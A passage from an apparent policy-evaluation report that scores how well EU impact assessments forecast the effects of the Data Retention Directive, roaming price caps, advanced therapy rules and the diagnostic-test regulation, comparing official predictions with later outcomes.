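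Officials had planned in 2005 for reliable statistics, and the directive required every state to send them each year. Only nine states could provide the full set for either 2008 or 2009. Seven states that had put the directive into national law sent none. In July 2010 the Commission asked governments for evidence that the data had been necessary, and ten replied with cases. Finland reported that the data had been "important" or "essential" in 56% of 3,405 requests. The Netherlands counted 24 court judgments in the first seven months of 2010 in which phone or internet records had been decisive. The Commission's evaluation does not compare how many crimes police solved with and without the directive, although some states had no retention law and could have served as a control group. The Commission still concluded that retention was a valuable tool.

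Later research has narrowed this gap only slightly. According to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, police told researchers in a 2020 study for the Commission that they had no reliable statistics on how often the records were decisive. An academic study published in 2026 compared 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 and found that crime fell after a state introduced retention, but only after a year or more. The cause appeared to be deterrence rather than arrests and prosecutions. In 2005 officials had based their case almost entirely on investigations, so the finding does not confirm their forecast, even if it holds up.

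### Messages that phone companies cannot see

In 2005 officials expected internet use to grow quickly, but they designed the directive around phone calls. A phone company knows both numbers in a call, but when someone sends a message through an app such as WhatsApp, the internet provider handles only a stream of data. The directive required the provider to record which customer was using which internet address and when, but not the addresses the customer contacted. These records could show that a suspect was online, but not whom the suspect was messaging.

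In the states that reported the type of data, internet records made up only about 8% of requests in 2008, partly because states could delay applying the internet rules until March 2009. The 2011 evaluation noted that "increasingly common forms of communication" fell outside the directive but did not quantify the loss.

Police now have more use for records linking an internet address to a customer, which can identify the person behind an online account. But many devices often share a single address at the same time, a problem that industry pointed out in 2005. Europol, the EU's police agency, therefore wants companies to store port numbers too, which help tell those devices apart. Many governments also want retention rules to cover messaging services. heise online's *Data Retention* describes a Council document in which several states consider including WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Threema.

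### The annulment

Officials spent less than two pages of the 2005 draft on fundamental rights. They called the interference with privacy proportionate and were "convinced" that the proposal would pass the test. In the memorandum published with the proposal, the European Commission added that existing data protection law made further data security rules unnecessary. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, disagreed and insisted in a September 2005 opinion that the Commission still had to demonstrate that the duty to retain data was necessary and proportionate (EDPS, 2005).

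Constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic struck down their national versions of the law between 2009 and 2011. In response, the Commission promised a revised directive but had not proposed one by 8 April 2014, when the EU Court of Justice annulled the original in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland.

The Court accepted that stored records could help fight serious crime. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. The directive also set no limits on which officials could see the data, required no approval by a judge or independent body, and gave too little protection against misuse. Lawmakers had added four short security principles to the proposal, but the Court found them inadequate.

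The directive set no limits on access to the records because of a choice that officials had explained in 2005. The EU treaties then had separate procedures for regulating business and for police cooperation. The Commission used its power over the internal market, which let it impose duties on companies but not on police. Officials considered proposing a companion law on access but saw "no real necessity" for one. In 2009 the Court upheld their choice of legal basis because the directive did not regulate access. In 2014 the lack of limits on access was one of the Court's reasons for striking the directive down.

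Commission officials assessed the proposal against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even though the Charter became binding only in December 2009. They confidently but wrongly predicted that the proposal would comply. This error mattered more than any of the errors about cost because breaching the Charter invalidated the whole directive.

### New rules and old figures

Since 2014 each member state has had its own rules or none. The Commission began work on a replacement with a call for evidence in May 2025. It planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and possibly propose a law by the middle of the year. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the Commission had published neither by July 2026, and that at least one influential member state had reservations. There are therefore no official forecasts yet of what new rules would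 cost or how much they would help.

The Commission has again asked governments for "facts and figures", according to a 2025 Council of the EU paper. Companies have again asked to be reimbursed for their costs. This time the Commission has said it will also consider non-legislative options, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation to inform an impact assessment*.

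The old statistics would be of limited use even if they were complete, because they describe a system the Court no longer allows. To fight serious crime, states may now require companies to keep traffic and location data only for selected people, places or periods. Few states have tried this, and governments answering a 2025 survey called it insufficient. However, the Court lets states require companies to keep internet addresses for all customers, under certain safeguards.

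Germany's government has proposed making internet providers store IP addresses for three months. The 2008 figures can still help in assessing this proposal, since 44% of police requests for internet records that year concerned data more than three months old. Some of those requests were for email or internet telephony records rather than IP addresses, and the sample was mostly British, but a new impact assessment could start by asking whether a similar share of requests would concern data that old.

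## EU mobile roaming rules: forecasts revised at each review

EU law on roaming, the use of a phone on a foreign network while travelling, has produced many statistics by which to judge it, whereas the Data Retention Directive left few. Lawmakers have capped roaming prices since 2007, and national regulators collect traffic and price figures from operators. The rules also expire on set dates, so officials have had to forecast the same market repeatedly.

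When a Swedish customer uses a phone in Spain, a Spanish operator carries the call or data and charges the Swedish operator a wholesale price. The customer pays the Swedish operator a retail price, which until 2017 usually included a surcharge for being abroad. Operators in holiday countries earn money from this trade, while operators whose customers travel a lot pay more than they receive. If a law bans the surcharge but leaves the wholesale price high, the Swedish operator may lose money on travellers and raise its domestic prices to compensate, even for customers who never leave Sweden. Economists call this the waterbed effect.

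### Caps first, then competition

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment of Policy Options* (2006) found little evidence that the market alone would bring roaming prices down. In 2007, lawmakers adopted the first caps, which covered voice calls, and told the Commission to review them before the end of 2008. In 2009, they extended the caps to texts and wholesale data and set them to expire on 30 June 2012.

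The next review found that operators obeyed the caps but charged prices close to them, according to Terävä's Commission presentation, *EU Roaming Regulation Review*. At the time, roaming within the EU brought in about €4.8 billion a year, or 4% of mobile revenue. Voice calls accounted for 71% of the roaming revenue and data for 17%.

In 2011 officials therefore turned to structural measures meant to create competition. The measures would let customers buy roaming from a company other than their domestic operator and give smaller companies a right to wholesale access. Officials rejected a compulsory spot market, in which operators would have traded roaming traffic anonymously, partly because it might have ended the cheap offers of multi-country alliances.

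The aim was to bring the difference between roaming and domestic prices close to zero. By 2016 the European Commission had concluded that roaming prices had fallen roughly in step with the caps but that a gap remained. Most people roam for a few days a year and have little reason to shop around. Lawmakers had already stopped waiting for competition and decided in 2015 to ban surcharges from 15 June 2017, on condition that the EU first fixed the wholesale market.

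### The forecasts of 2016

The 2016 impact assessment had to find a wholesale cap low enough for operators to manage without surcharges, yet high enough for host operators to recover their costs. Officials assumed that travellers would use their phones abroad exactly as they did at home. For Sweden, they multiplied 12.1 days abroad a year by 266 MB of data a day, then by 19.2 million subscriptions, of which 32% would roam. This gave nearly 20 million GB. They did the same for the other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, wherever they had the figures:

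| | Actual, 2014 | Forecast, 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls (million minutes) | 6,129 | 7,864 | 28% |
| Texts (million) | 4,853 | 5,113 | 5% |
| Data (million GB) | 12.0 | 122.6 | 919% |

The consultancy TERA estimated that carrying this traffic would cost a host operator between €2.80 per gigabyte in Finland and €6.70 in Malta, with an average of €4.00 across the 29 national estimates. The wholesale cap at the time was €50 per gigabyte. Officials proposed lowering it to €8.50, which was still above the highest estimate. At that price, the data in the forecast would cost €1.04 billion a year.

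Officials then tested whether operators could afford this. Of the 127 that answered their questionnaire, 64 had supplied enough data. With the old caps, 66% of these 64 operators would have avoided a loss on roaming, and 19% would have lost more than 5% of their domestic margin. With the proposed caps, the shares were 88% and 2%. Separate caps for each country were more complicated and gave nearly the same result, so officials chose a single cap.

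They described their traffic forecast as probably on the high side, which made the test a gauge of the worst case.

### Predicted and actual traffic

Data use grew faster than officials expected. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2019), the first full review of the new rules, reports that roaming data use in each of the three quarters from July 2017 was about five times its level a year earlier. In summer 2018 it was 12 times its level two years earlier. In the first summer, the volume of calls made also exceeded the forecast, at 2.5 times that of the summer before.

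The review measures growth from 2016, while the forecast starts from 2014, so comparing them requires an assumption about growth in between. A fivefold rise matches the forecast only if roaming data doubled between 2014 and the last year before the ban. That seems too slow, because officials expected domestic data use to quadruple in three years. At that pace, roaming data would have roughly tripled to 36 million GB by the last year before the ban. It would then have reached 180 million GB in the first year without surcharges and 360 million GB in the second, when it was about ten times the level before the ban.

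| | Forecast for 2017 | First year (estimate) | Second year (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming data, million GB | 123 | 180 | 360 |
| Cost at the proposed cap of €8.50 | €1.0 billion | €1.5 billion | €3.1 billion |
| Average cap in force, per GB | – | €6.85 | €5.25 |
| Cost at the cap in force | – | €1.2 billion | €1.9 billion |

On these assumptions, the forecast scores 0.68 for the first year, an underestimate outside the 25% tolerance band. The true score may be lower, because roaming data in spring 2018 was 15 times its level two years earlier, which suggests it was already growing very quickly before June 2017.

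The estimated cost rose by less than the traffic because lawmakers had not adopted the €8.50 cap. They set it at €7.70 for 2017, with yearly cuts to €6 in 2018, €4.50 in 2019 and, by 2022, €2.50. These cuts offset more than half of the extra cost in both years. The actual cost was lower still because large operators negotiate prices below the cap.

Operators also pay much of this money to each other, so an operator loses only on the part of its customers' traffic abroad that exceeds foreign visitors' traffic on its own network. Officials were worried about Finland, among other countries. They expected an average Finnish customer to use about 4 GB abroad each year, with visitors' use offsetting all but a tenth of it. With calls and texts, this would cost the operator €4.00 a year at the proposed caps, or 2.5% of the €160 it earned from that customer. If the customer used twice as much data,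 the cost would be about €7.30 at the proposed caps and about €4 at the 2019 caps.

### Where the losses occurred

Lawmakers had also made an exception for operators that would lose at least 3% of their margin on mobile services by offering roaming without surcharges. If an operator can show this, the national regulator may let it charge a small surcharge for a year. It must apply again each year to keep doing so.

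In the first year, regulators granted 44 of these exemptions, 14 to operators with their own networks and 30 to virtual operators, which sell mobile service over another company's network. Europe had at least 91 network operators and more than 330 virtual operators, so about one in ten got an exemption. That is fairly close to the result of the 2016 test, in which 7% of operators would have lost more than 3% of their margin, although officials had warned against reading the test as a forecast of applications.

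It was much worse at predicting which countries' network operators would need exemptions. At the proposed caps, the countries with the highest expected costs relative to revenue were Austria, Ireland, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Of these, only Finland had operators that needed exemptions. All the operators in Estonia and Lithuania also got them, as did all those in Poland from 2018. Officials had estimated the cost at 0.5% of revenue in Lithuania and 0.3% in Poland, and had no figure for Estonia's traffic balance.

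The main cause was probably that officials used traffic balances from 2013 and 2014. In those years foreign visitors to Lithuania and Poland used at least as much roaming data as Lithuanians and Poles did abroad, so officials entered the net cost of data as zero. By 2019 the Commission described both as countries whose customers used far more abroad than visitors used there. Domestic data was also very cheap. In Lithuania officials estimated the retail price at €6.10 per GB, which was less than the wholesale cap they proposed. The test of individual operators could not correct the mistake, because the sample included only one operator from Poland and none from Estonia or Lithuania.

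The exemptions limited the damage from this error, and customers still gained. In Finland and Estonia, data use abroad almost tripled in the first year because surcharges were much lower than before and operators applied them sparingly.

As the caps fell, operators needed fewer exemptions. Regulators granted 37 in the second year and 23 between June and October 2019, when some renewals were still possible. No Estonian network operator applied again. Polish operators began to profit from roaming, and in October 2019 a network operator had its request refused for the first time. By 2024 only a few virtual operators still had exemptions, according to BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators.

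A second safeguard, the fair use policy, lets operators act against people who roam permanently on a cheap foreign contract and limit roaming data on unlimited or very cheap plans. The allowance must be at least twice the price of the plan divided by the wholesale cap. For a plan costing €20 before tax, the minimum was 5.2 GB in 2017 and 30.8 GB in 2025. A customer who used all of it would cost an operator paying the cap €40 in either year. A falling cap therefore doesn't reduce the operator's worst-case cost on such a plan, and BEREC has suggested changing the formula so that allowances grow more slowly.

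### Lower caps or cheaper networks

The 2017 rules were due to expire in June 2022. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) for their renewal repeated the test of operators' losses, with a new model of wholesale costs and an evaluation of what would have happened without the rules. Lawmakers extended the ban on surcharges to 2032 and set further yearly cuts in the cap on wholesale data prices, down to €1 per GB in 2027.

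The exemptions may have dwindled because of these caps, or because carrying data became so cheap that prices would have dropped anyway. There is strong evidence that it became cheaper. In 2016 the estimated cost of a gigabyte averaged €4.00. In 2024 and 2025 a newer model, by the consultancy Axon, put the average between €0.41 and €0.55. Differences between the two models can hardly explain a fall this large. BEREC (2026) found that operators paid each other an average of €0.57 per GB in the third quarter of 2025, less than half the cap of €1.30, so the cap no longer sets the price for most of this traffic.

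But lower network costs can't explain the change in June 2017, when the cap fell from €50 to €7.70 in a single day. Before then, wholesale data prices were well above estimated costs in every member state, so cheaper networks had not been enough to bring prices down to cost.

Roaming outside the EEA offers another test, because networks have become cheaper there too but these caps do not apply. In the third quarter of 2025, European customers travelling there paid an average of €4.42 per GB. This retail price includes the home operator's margin and has also been falling for years, but it is still nearly eight times the wholesale price within the EEA, where most customers pay no surcharge.

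The most recent cut lowered the wholesale cap on data from €1.55 to €1.30 in January 2025. BEREC concluded that average wholesale prices had not fallen correspondingly, but in its own figures the price of data fell from €0.67 to €0.57 that quarter, nearly in proportion to the cap. The price then rose to €0.61 before returning to €0.57. A drop in a single quarter is not enough to establish whether the cap caused it.

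Virtual operators still depend on the caps. They have no network to host foreign visitors, so they have nothing to trade, and many pay prices close to the cap. Network operators that resold roaming calls to them earned a gross margin of 23–36% between 2019 and 2024. In BEREC's view, the exemptions ease this problem without removing its cause, because a virtual operator that uses one must charge its customers more than its competitors do.

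The most likely explanation is that the caps made it possible to end surcharges in 2017, and that falling costs then let lawmakers keep lowering the caps without forcing host operators to sell at a loss. The €2.50 cap for 2022 was already below TERA's 2017 cost estimate for every country. If costs had stayed the same, the schedule would have caused host operators losses, and the exemptions, which protect only the operators whose customers travel, would not have helped them.

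### Domestic prices and the next review

After seven years, BEREC found no sign of the waterbed effect. It says the effect is hard to measure, because inflation, competition and the cost of building networks also move domestic prices. Revenue figures do not support the original fear either. Operators earned an average of €11.53 per customer per month in the third quarter of 2025. The 2016 assessment's figure for 2014 works out at €14.30, or about €13.30 without Britain. The comparison is rough because companies divide the price of bundles between mobile and other services in different ways. BEREC also found no evidence that the rules had driven any provider out of the market.

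The Commission published its latest review in June 2025 and has scheduled the next full one for June 2029, according to a European Commission report on telecoms law. That will be more than two years after the last planned cut in the cap. If costs keep falling in the meantime, the gap between the cap and the cost will widen, and virtual operators will pay for it.

Officials may need a new traffic forecast sooner, because in autumn 2026 the Commission opened negotiations to bring Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia under the same rules. As in 2016, operators' losses will depend on how much more people use their phones once surcharges end and on which way the traffic flows. Past traffic balances have already proved poor predictors of that direction.

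## EU rules on gene, cell and tissue therapies: which products arrived

In 2005 the Commission proposed rules for medicines made from genes, cells and tissues. Companies had yet to develop many of these medicines, so officials had to estimate how many would be submitted for approval without knowing what most of them would be. Officials forecasting roaming traffic could at least start from an existing market.

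EU law calls these medicines advanced therapies and divides them into three kinds. A gene therapy treats a disease by adding or changing genetic material. Doctors may deliver the material directly into the body, often inside a disabled virus, or return cells to the patient after a laboratory has altered them. A somatic cell therapy uses living cells that a laboratory has substantially altered, or that will do a different job in the patient than they did in the donor. A tissue-engineered product uses such cells to repair or replace a tissue, such as knee cartilage. Moving untreated cartilage from one part of the body to another is an ordinary transplant, which these rules do not cover.

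### One route for three technologies

In 2005 EU medicines law already covered gene and cell therapies. Neither it nor the rules on medical devices covered tissue-engineered products, so each country decided for itself how to regulate them, and no such product was on sale in every member state.

In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared six options. One was to let notified bodies approve the products, as they do for medical devices. Officials rejected it because they doubted that any single national body had the expertise. They also considered letting countries approve products made from a patient's own cells, but every country would then have had to build up its own experts. Some companies wanted a separate law for tissue engineering, but officials chose a single law for gene, cell and tissue therapies because most of the principles for testing them were the same.

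The result was Regulation 1394/2007, which has applied since 30 December 2008. A company applies to the European Medicines Agency, where a specialist Committee for Advanced Therapies drafts an opinion. The Agency's general committee for human medicines adopts the final opinion, and the Commission then grants an authorisation valid in every member state.

### What officials expected

Officials said their analysis "primarily focuses" on tissue engineering. This was reasonable because gene and cell therapies would face much the same requirements with or without the law, so most of the change would be for tissue engineering. But this focus meant that nearly all the evidence about products, firms and hospitals came from one technology.

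Both market studies behind the assessment were about tissue engineering. The Commission's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies ran them with outside researchers, including the German Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research. The first study found 113 companies in 2003, many with fewer than 50 employees. They had 35 products on the European market, mostly skin and knee cartilage, and 90% of these used the patient's own cells. Companies expected most new products over the next five years to use the patient's own cells too. Officials added that heart valves, blood vessels and heart muscle could reach the market soon. For the second study, researchers sent questionnaires to 117 companies, and 20 completed them.

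Officials put worldwide sales at no more than €60 million a year and the market's potential at about €100 billion. Husing (2004), in *Large potentials for tissue engineering?*, summed up the Fraunhofer institute's analysis as "Large potentials, little success". The Commission said in a press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *European Commission focuses on human tissue engineering potential* (2004), that the existing products had no unique life-saving function and that insurers were reluctant to pay for them. In the impact assessment, officials acknowledged that companies needed reimbursement to reach the market's full potential, but left reimbursement to national governments.

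Officials calculated only one cost of approval, the Agency's fees. A large company with a conventional drug would pay about €320,000 for scientific advice, an inspection and the assessment of its application. A small company with a tissue-engineered product would pay €241,000 if it succeeded and €8,700 if it failed. Officials expected the required clinical trials to delay a product's first sale, but they did not estimate what the trials would cost. Experts thought about half of companies would cope well and a fifth would need substantial changes.

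The financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a different document, contains the forecast of how many products would seek approval. To estimate the Agency's income, officials wrote three scenarios for 2008–2012, assuming that 80% of applications would succeed. The scenarios covered all advanced therapies together and gave no separate figures for each technology. The table adds up their yearly figures and compares the totals with the outcome in the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2014), the Commission's first review of the law.

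| | Conservative | Average | Optimistic | Outcome, January 2009 to June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for approval | 17 | 44 | 76 | 10 |
| Approvals | 14 | 35 | 61 | 4 |
| Requests for scientific advice | 95 | 168 | 245 | 93 |

The law started a year later than officials had assumed, and the review covers four and a half years instead of five. Subtracting half of the final year's forecast leaves 14.5 applications in the conservative scenario, for a score of 1.45, so even the most cautious forecast was too high. The average scenario has a score of 3.75.

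The same adjustment gives the conservative forecast for scientific advice a score of 0.83, which is within the tolerance band. Companies were about as interested in developing these therapies as officials had cautiously expected, but fewer than expected had a product ready to submit. Officials were also roughly right about therapies already on the market, for which they expected between 4 and 11 applications and received 5. For new products, they expected between 13 and 65 but received only 5.

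Development takes longer than the scenarios allowed. In its review, the Commission noted that a medicine can take more than ten years to get from the laboratory to authorisation, and that fewer than a quarter of the substances tested in clinical trials are authorised. Up to 250 advanced therapies were in EU trials between 2004 and 2010, so there was no shortage of research. The small companies and non-profit organisations that sponsored almost 70% of the trials usually lacked money and regulatory experience.

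One incentive in the law lets small companies have the Agency certify their early laboratory data. Officials thought a certificate would be a strong selling point when a company licensed its technology to a larger firm, but only three companies had asked for one by mid-2013.

### The record to 2026

Applications reached the number in the average scenario only in 2024, the law's sixteenth year. According to the European Medicines Agency's *CAT quarterly highlights and approved ATMPs* (2026), companies had submitted about 50 by May 2026. They had withdrawn 13, and 4 were still under assessment. Of the applications no longer under assessment, about 70% had ended in a positive opinion, not far below the 80% officials had assumed.

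The Commission had authorised 32 products by late June 2026, and the authorisation of one more, a gene therapy, was pending:

| | Authorised 2009–2017 | Authorised 2018–June 2026 | Ended since | Still authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | 3 | 20 | 4 | 19 |
| Cell therapy | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tissue engineering | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 23 | 9 | 23 |

Until 2017 tissue-engineered products were the largest group, so an evaluation that year might have found that officials had chosen the right technology to study. No tissue-engineered product has been approved since. Three of the four approved products treat knee cartilage and the fourth repairs the surface of the eye. All four use the patient's own cells, as companies had predicted. The Commission has not authorised any engineered skin, bone, heart valve or blood vessel. The maker of Jelrix, another product made from patients'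 own cartilage cells, withdrew its application in 2025 after two negative draft opinions.

Twenty of the 23 products authorised since 2018 are gene therapies. Seven of these are CAR-T therapies, which involve taking immune cells from a cancer patient, adding a gene that helps them recognise the cancer, and returning them to the patient. The EU classes CAR-T therapies as gene therapies because they contain altered genes, although they are also living cells. It authorised the first two, Kymriah and Yescarta, on the same day in August 2018.

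In 2005 officials wrote that tissue-engineering companies did not use genetically modified cells and did not intend to in the coming years. They were right about those companies, since none of the four authorised tissue products contains such cells. But 13 of the 23 authorised gene therapies consist of genetically modified cells. Of these, 7 are CAR-T therapies and 6 use modified blood stem cells.

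### Products made in hospitals

Officials worried that central approval would overburden hospitals that made treatments for their own patients. They proposed to exempt products that a single hospital prepared and used, on a prescription for an individual patient. Lawmakers instead allowed a product to be made outside the hospital, as long as it was made in the same country, and added a requirement that it be prepared on a "non-routine" basis. Countries have since disagreed about what "non-routine" means.

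In 2005 officials expected that only "a very minor fraction" of hospitals and tissue banks would need central approval, and that hospitals would not compete much with companies in the short to medium term. They based this on 21 interviews in Germany, France and Britain, all about tissue engineering.

By April 2012, national authorities had allowed about 60 uses of advanced therapies without central approval. Some of these fell under other provisions, such as one that lets a doctor order an unauthorised medicine for a particular patient. By September 2013, the Commission had authorised four products. One central authorisation can serve patients across the whole EU, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that national exceptions were an important route to treatment in the early years.

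Some countries capped the number of patients for an exempt product, while others set no limit and decided case by case. In its review, the Commission warned that a broad exemption would discourage companies from seeking approval, because their competitors in hospitals did not have to produce the same evidence. Patients could also lose out, since each hospital would learn only from its own few patients and would not have to share bad results with other countries.

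The exemption also makes it hard to find out what happened to the products that existed before the law. Member states reported 31, of which 16 contained cartilage cells, though some countries did not report and others may have listed the same product twice. Only five products from before the law had gone through the central route by mid-2013. Hospitals kept using a significant number of the others under national exceptions, but nobody has established how many disappeared.

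The forecast about hospitals therefore has no score. In its reform of EU pharmaceutical law, the Commission proposed that national authorities collect data on exempt products every year and that the Agency publish them, according to Euronews' *What is the hospital exemption and why does it matter* (2024). Pink Sheet's *EU Pharma Revision Of Hospital Exemptions For ATMPs 'Is Unsatisfactory'* reports that the industry association ARM was not satisfied with the proposed changes.

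### The wrong number and the wrong mix

Overestimating the number of applications did little harm to the design of the law, because the central route works the same way for 10 applications as for 44. Officials used the forecast to plan the Agency's budget. The Commission had already disclosed that, in the conservative scenario, the Agency would lose a small sum on advanced therapies, between €0.9 million and €1.3 million a year.

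Officials never forecast the mix of technologies in numbers, so the accuracy of their expectations can't be scored, but their focus on tissue engineering influenced several choices. For example, they argued against giving the specialist committee full independence partly because tissue-engineered products had sales of only €60 million, less than a typical drug. But the committee would also assess gene and cell therapies. By 2014 up to five of the Agency's committees could be involved in a single application, and small companies found the procedure cumbersome. Officials had other reasons for this structure, such as keeping decisions consistent across all medicines, so they might have chosen it anyway.

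The clearest harm concerns the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms, which also apply to many gene therapies. Officials knew in 2005 that a medicine containing such organisms needed an environmental risk assessment. They did not change this requirement because the proposal was not meant to alter the rules for gene therapies, and in tissue engineering they considered genetic modification "a theoretical issue for the moment". But genetic modification was a practical issue for the products that came to dominate approvals. According to the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025), developers now face overlapping requirements that cause delays without a matching gain in safety.

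The error about the mix of therapies was therefore more harmful to the design of the law, even though only the forecast of application numbers can be scored. The harm would have been much greater if officials had accepted the proposal for a separate law on tissue engineering, which would have covered only four approvals in 17 years. Instead, they covered gene, cell and tissue therapies in one law, so it still worked when a different technology grew faster. They also put the detailed testing requirements in an annex that the Commission can amend without a new law, and it did so for advanced therapies in 2009. The AI Act had no such protection at first, because general-purpose models became a separate category only after its impact assessment.

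The legal definitions of the three kinds of therapy have been harder to keep up to date. The Commission already wanted to clarify them in 2014, partly because it was unclear which rules applied to new devices that could collect, process and reinject a patient's cells in one procedure. In December 2025 it proposed the European Biotech Act, which would amend the 2007 regulation and let the Commission update the definitions itself. Sidley reports that the Act would also exempt some therapies in clinical trials from the environmental risk assessment if they pose little or no risk, such as those using viruses that can't replicate and carry no resistance genes. The Commission's supporting analysis, *European Biotech Act* (2026), reached the Council in June 2026, more than five months after the proposal.

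## EU rules on diagnostic tests: how many certifiers would be ready

In the EU, notified bodies certify diagnostic tests, whereas a single agency assesses advanced therapies. When the EU tightened its rules on diagnostic tests, makers could keep selling them only if enough notified bodies were ready to check them in time.

A diagnostic test examines a sample, such as blood or saliva, outside the body. The law covers laboratory chemicals, home pregnancy tests and genetic tests, among others. Under a 1998 directive, certifiers called notified bodies checked only home tests and those on a short list, which included tests for HIV, hepatitis and blood groups. Makers of all other tests declared their own compliance. A newly invented test for a dangerous infection needed no outside check until lawmakers added it to the list, and by 2012 they had added none.

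Regulation 2017/746, adopted in April 2017, replaced the list with general rules that put every test into one of four risk classes. The last column shows how many tests industry thought each class would contain:

| Class | Example | Check before sale | Tests on sale (2012 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sample container | Maker alone, unless sterile | 2,000–4,000 |
| B | Home pregnancy test | Notified body, mainly of the maker's quality system | 20,000 |
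| C | Home blood glucose test | Notified body, also of the technical files | 14,000 |
| D | HIV test | Notified body, of every test | 2,000–4,000 |

The regulation also covers genetic tests that predict a person's risk of a disease. Hospital laboratories may still make tests for their own patients, under certain conditions.

### The forecast of 2012

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012) implies that 90–95% of the 40,000 tests would need a notified body, compared with 15–20% under the directive. About 29,800 tests, or 75%, would need one for the first time. In 2021 the Commission estimated that about 80% of tests would need one, compared with 8% under the directive, so 72% would need one for the first time. The forecast of how many tests would be affected therefore seems to have been good, although both figures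 are estimates.

Officials based their cost estimate on data that the industry association supplied from 11 manufacturers. They expected a manufacturer to spend an average of €1,220 on fees, documents and new labels for a class B test and €14,906 for a class C test. They put the total at €170 million in the first year and another €255 million over the next four. They concluded that the cost to each manufacturer did "not appear unreasonably high", but they never estimated the number of manufacturers. A firm with ten class B tests and five class C tests would have paid about €87,000 in the first year. Small and medium-sized firms made up 90% of the sector.

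In August 2011 there were 78 notified bodies for medical devices, and 25 of them could certify diagnostic tests. Officials wanted stricter control of these bodies, especially after a French company that held a certificate had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Every notified body would have to apply for authorisation again. The European Commission wanted this finished within three years of the law's entry into force and expected some bodies to drop out. Officials calculated that inspections would take 36 working days per body, or 2,808 for all 78.

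The annex on diagnostic tests has no such calculation for the work notified bodies would have to do. It recommends a five-year transition, but as a way to soften the cost for manufacturers. Officials named a "smooth transition" as a sign of success. They expected the new system to keep the "flexibility, speed and low costs" of the old one, in which a notified body took 10 to 15 weeks on average to assess a device.

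These predictions were inconsistent, and anyone could have noticed this in 2012. By the officials' own figures, the number of tests that needed a notified body would grow about fivefold while the number of bodies fell.

### What the notified bodies managed

Notified bodies have reported their progress since 2021, first to the Commission and then to a team that it hired. The latest results are in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which got answers from every body:

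| | Bodies authorised for diagnostic tests | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 6 | 512 | 31 |
| April 2022 | Under 10 | 648 | 125 |
| March 2023 | 10 | 950 | 331 |
| February 2024 | 12 | 1,634 | 798 |
| February 2025 | 14 | 2,395 | 1,490 |
| February 2026 | 19 | 3,418 | 2,318 |

The number of bodies fell, as officials had expected, and in 2026 it was still only three-quarters of the 2011 total. But officials gave no figure, so their prediction would have been equally correct with 24 bodies or with two.

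In February 2026, 12 notified bodies reported how long they took to issue a new certificate once they had a contract with the maker. None took less than six months, and eight took 13 to 18 months when they had to check a product as well as the maker's quality system. The prediction was 10 to 15 weeks, which gives it a score of about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the predicted figure came from notified bodies in 2008 and covered medical devices in general, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in definition. Makers also had to wait for the contract itself, though usually for less than two months.

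The forecast of cost can't be scored in the same way, because the survey has no figures on fees for diagnostic tests.

### Two postponements

The regulation was due to apply in full from 26 May 2022. Tests that already had a certificate under the directive could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest, but all the others in classes B, C and D needed a new certificate by the first date. In January 2022, with four months to go, lawmakers gave makers more time. In 2024 they did so again:

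| Tests already on sale | Original deadline | Set in 2022 | Set in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class D | May 2022 | May 2025 | December 2027 |
| Class C | May 2022 | May 2026 | December 2028 |
| Class B and sterile class A | May 2022 | May 2027 | December 2029 |

The transition for class B tests has grown from five years to more than twelve. New tests got no extension and have needed a certificate since May 2022.

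Lawmakers attached conditions to the second postponement because they had learned that makers would otherwise wait for the next extension. A maker keeps the extra time only if it applies to a notified body by May 2025 for class D tests, May 2026 for class C or May 2027 for class B, and signs a contract by September of the same year.

### The calculation that officials left out

Dividing the number of files by the number of certifiers, and then by five, would have given the number each certifier had to check per year. Comparing that with how many a certifier can check in a year would have shown whether five years was enough.

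The last of these figures was unknown in 2012 but can now be estimated. In the year to February 2025, 12 to 14 bodies issued 692 certificates. In the following year, 14 to 19 bodies issued 828. That is about 50 certificates per body in each year.

The workload estimate can leave out class B, because its checks mostly concern the maker's quality system. That leaves 14,000 tests in class C and about 3,000 in class D. The final law lets a notified body check only a representative sample of the files for most class C tests, an option officials had mentioned in 2012. The table uses an illustrative sample of one in five.

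| | Files | Bodies | Years | Files per body per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class C and D files, every body ready at once | 17,000 | 25 | 5 | 136 |
| One class C file in five, every body ready at once | 5,800 | 25 | 5 | 46 |
| The same, with bodies ready after three years | 5,800 | 25 | 2 | 116 |
| The same, with the six bodies of 2021 | 5,800 | 6 | 2 | 483 |

A notified body that handles 50 files a year could manage only the second row, which requires heavy sampling and 25 bodies that start work on the day the law enters into force. Officials had allowed up to three years to authorise those bodies. The makers' five-year period ran at the same time, so makers might have had only two years to get a certificate.

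The estimate of 50 is rough because it includes renewed and amended certificates, which may take less work than new ones, and because one certificate for a quality system can involve several files. Even if the bodies could handle twice as many files, they could not reach the figures in the first, third and fourth rows.

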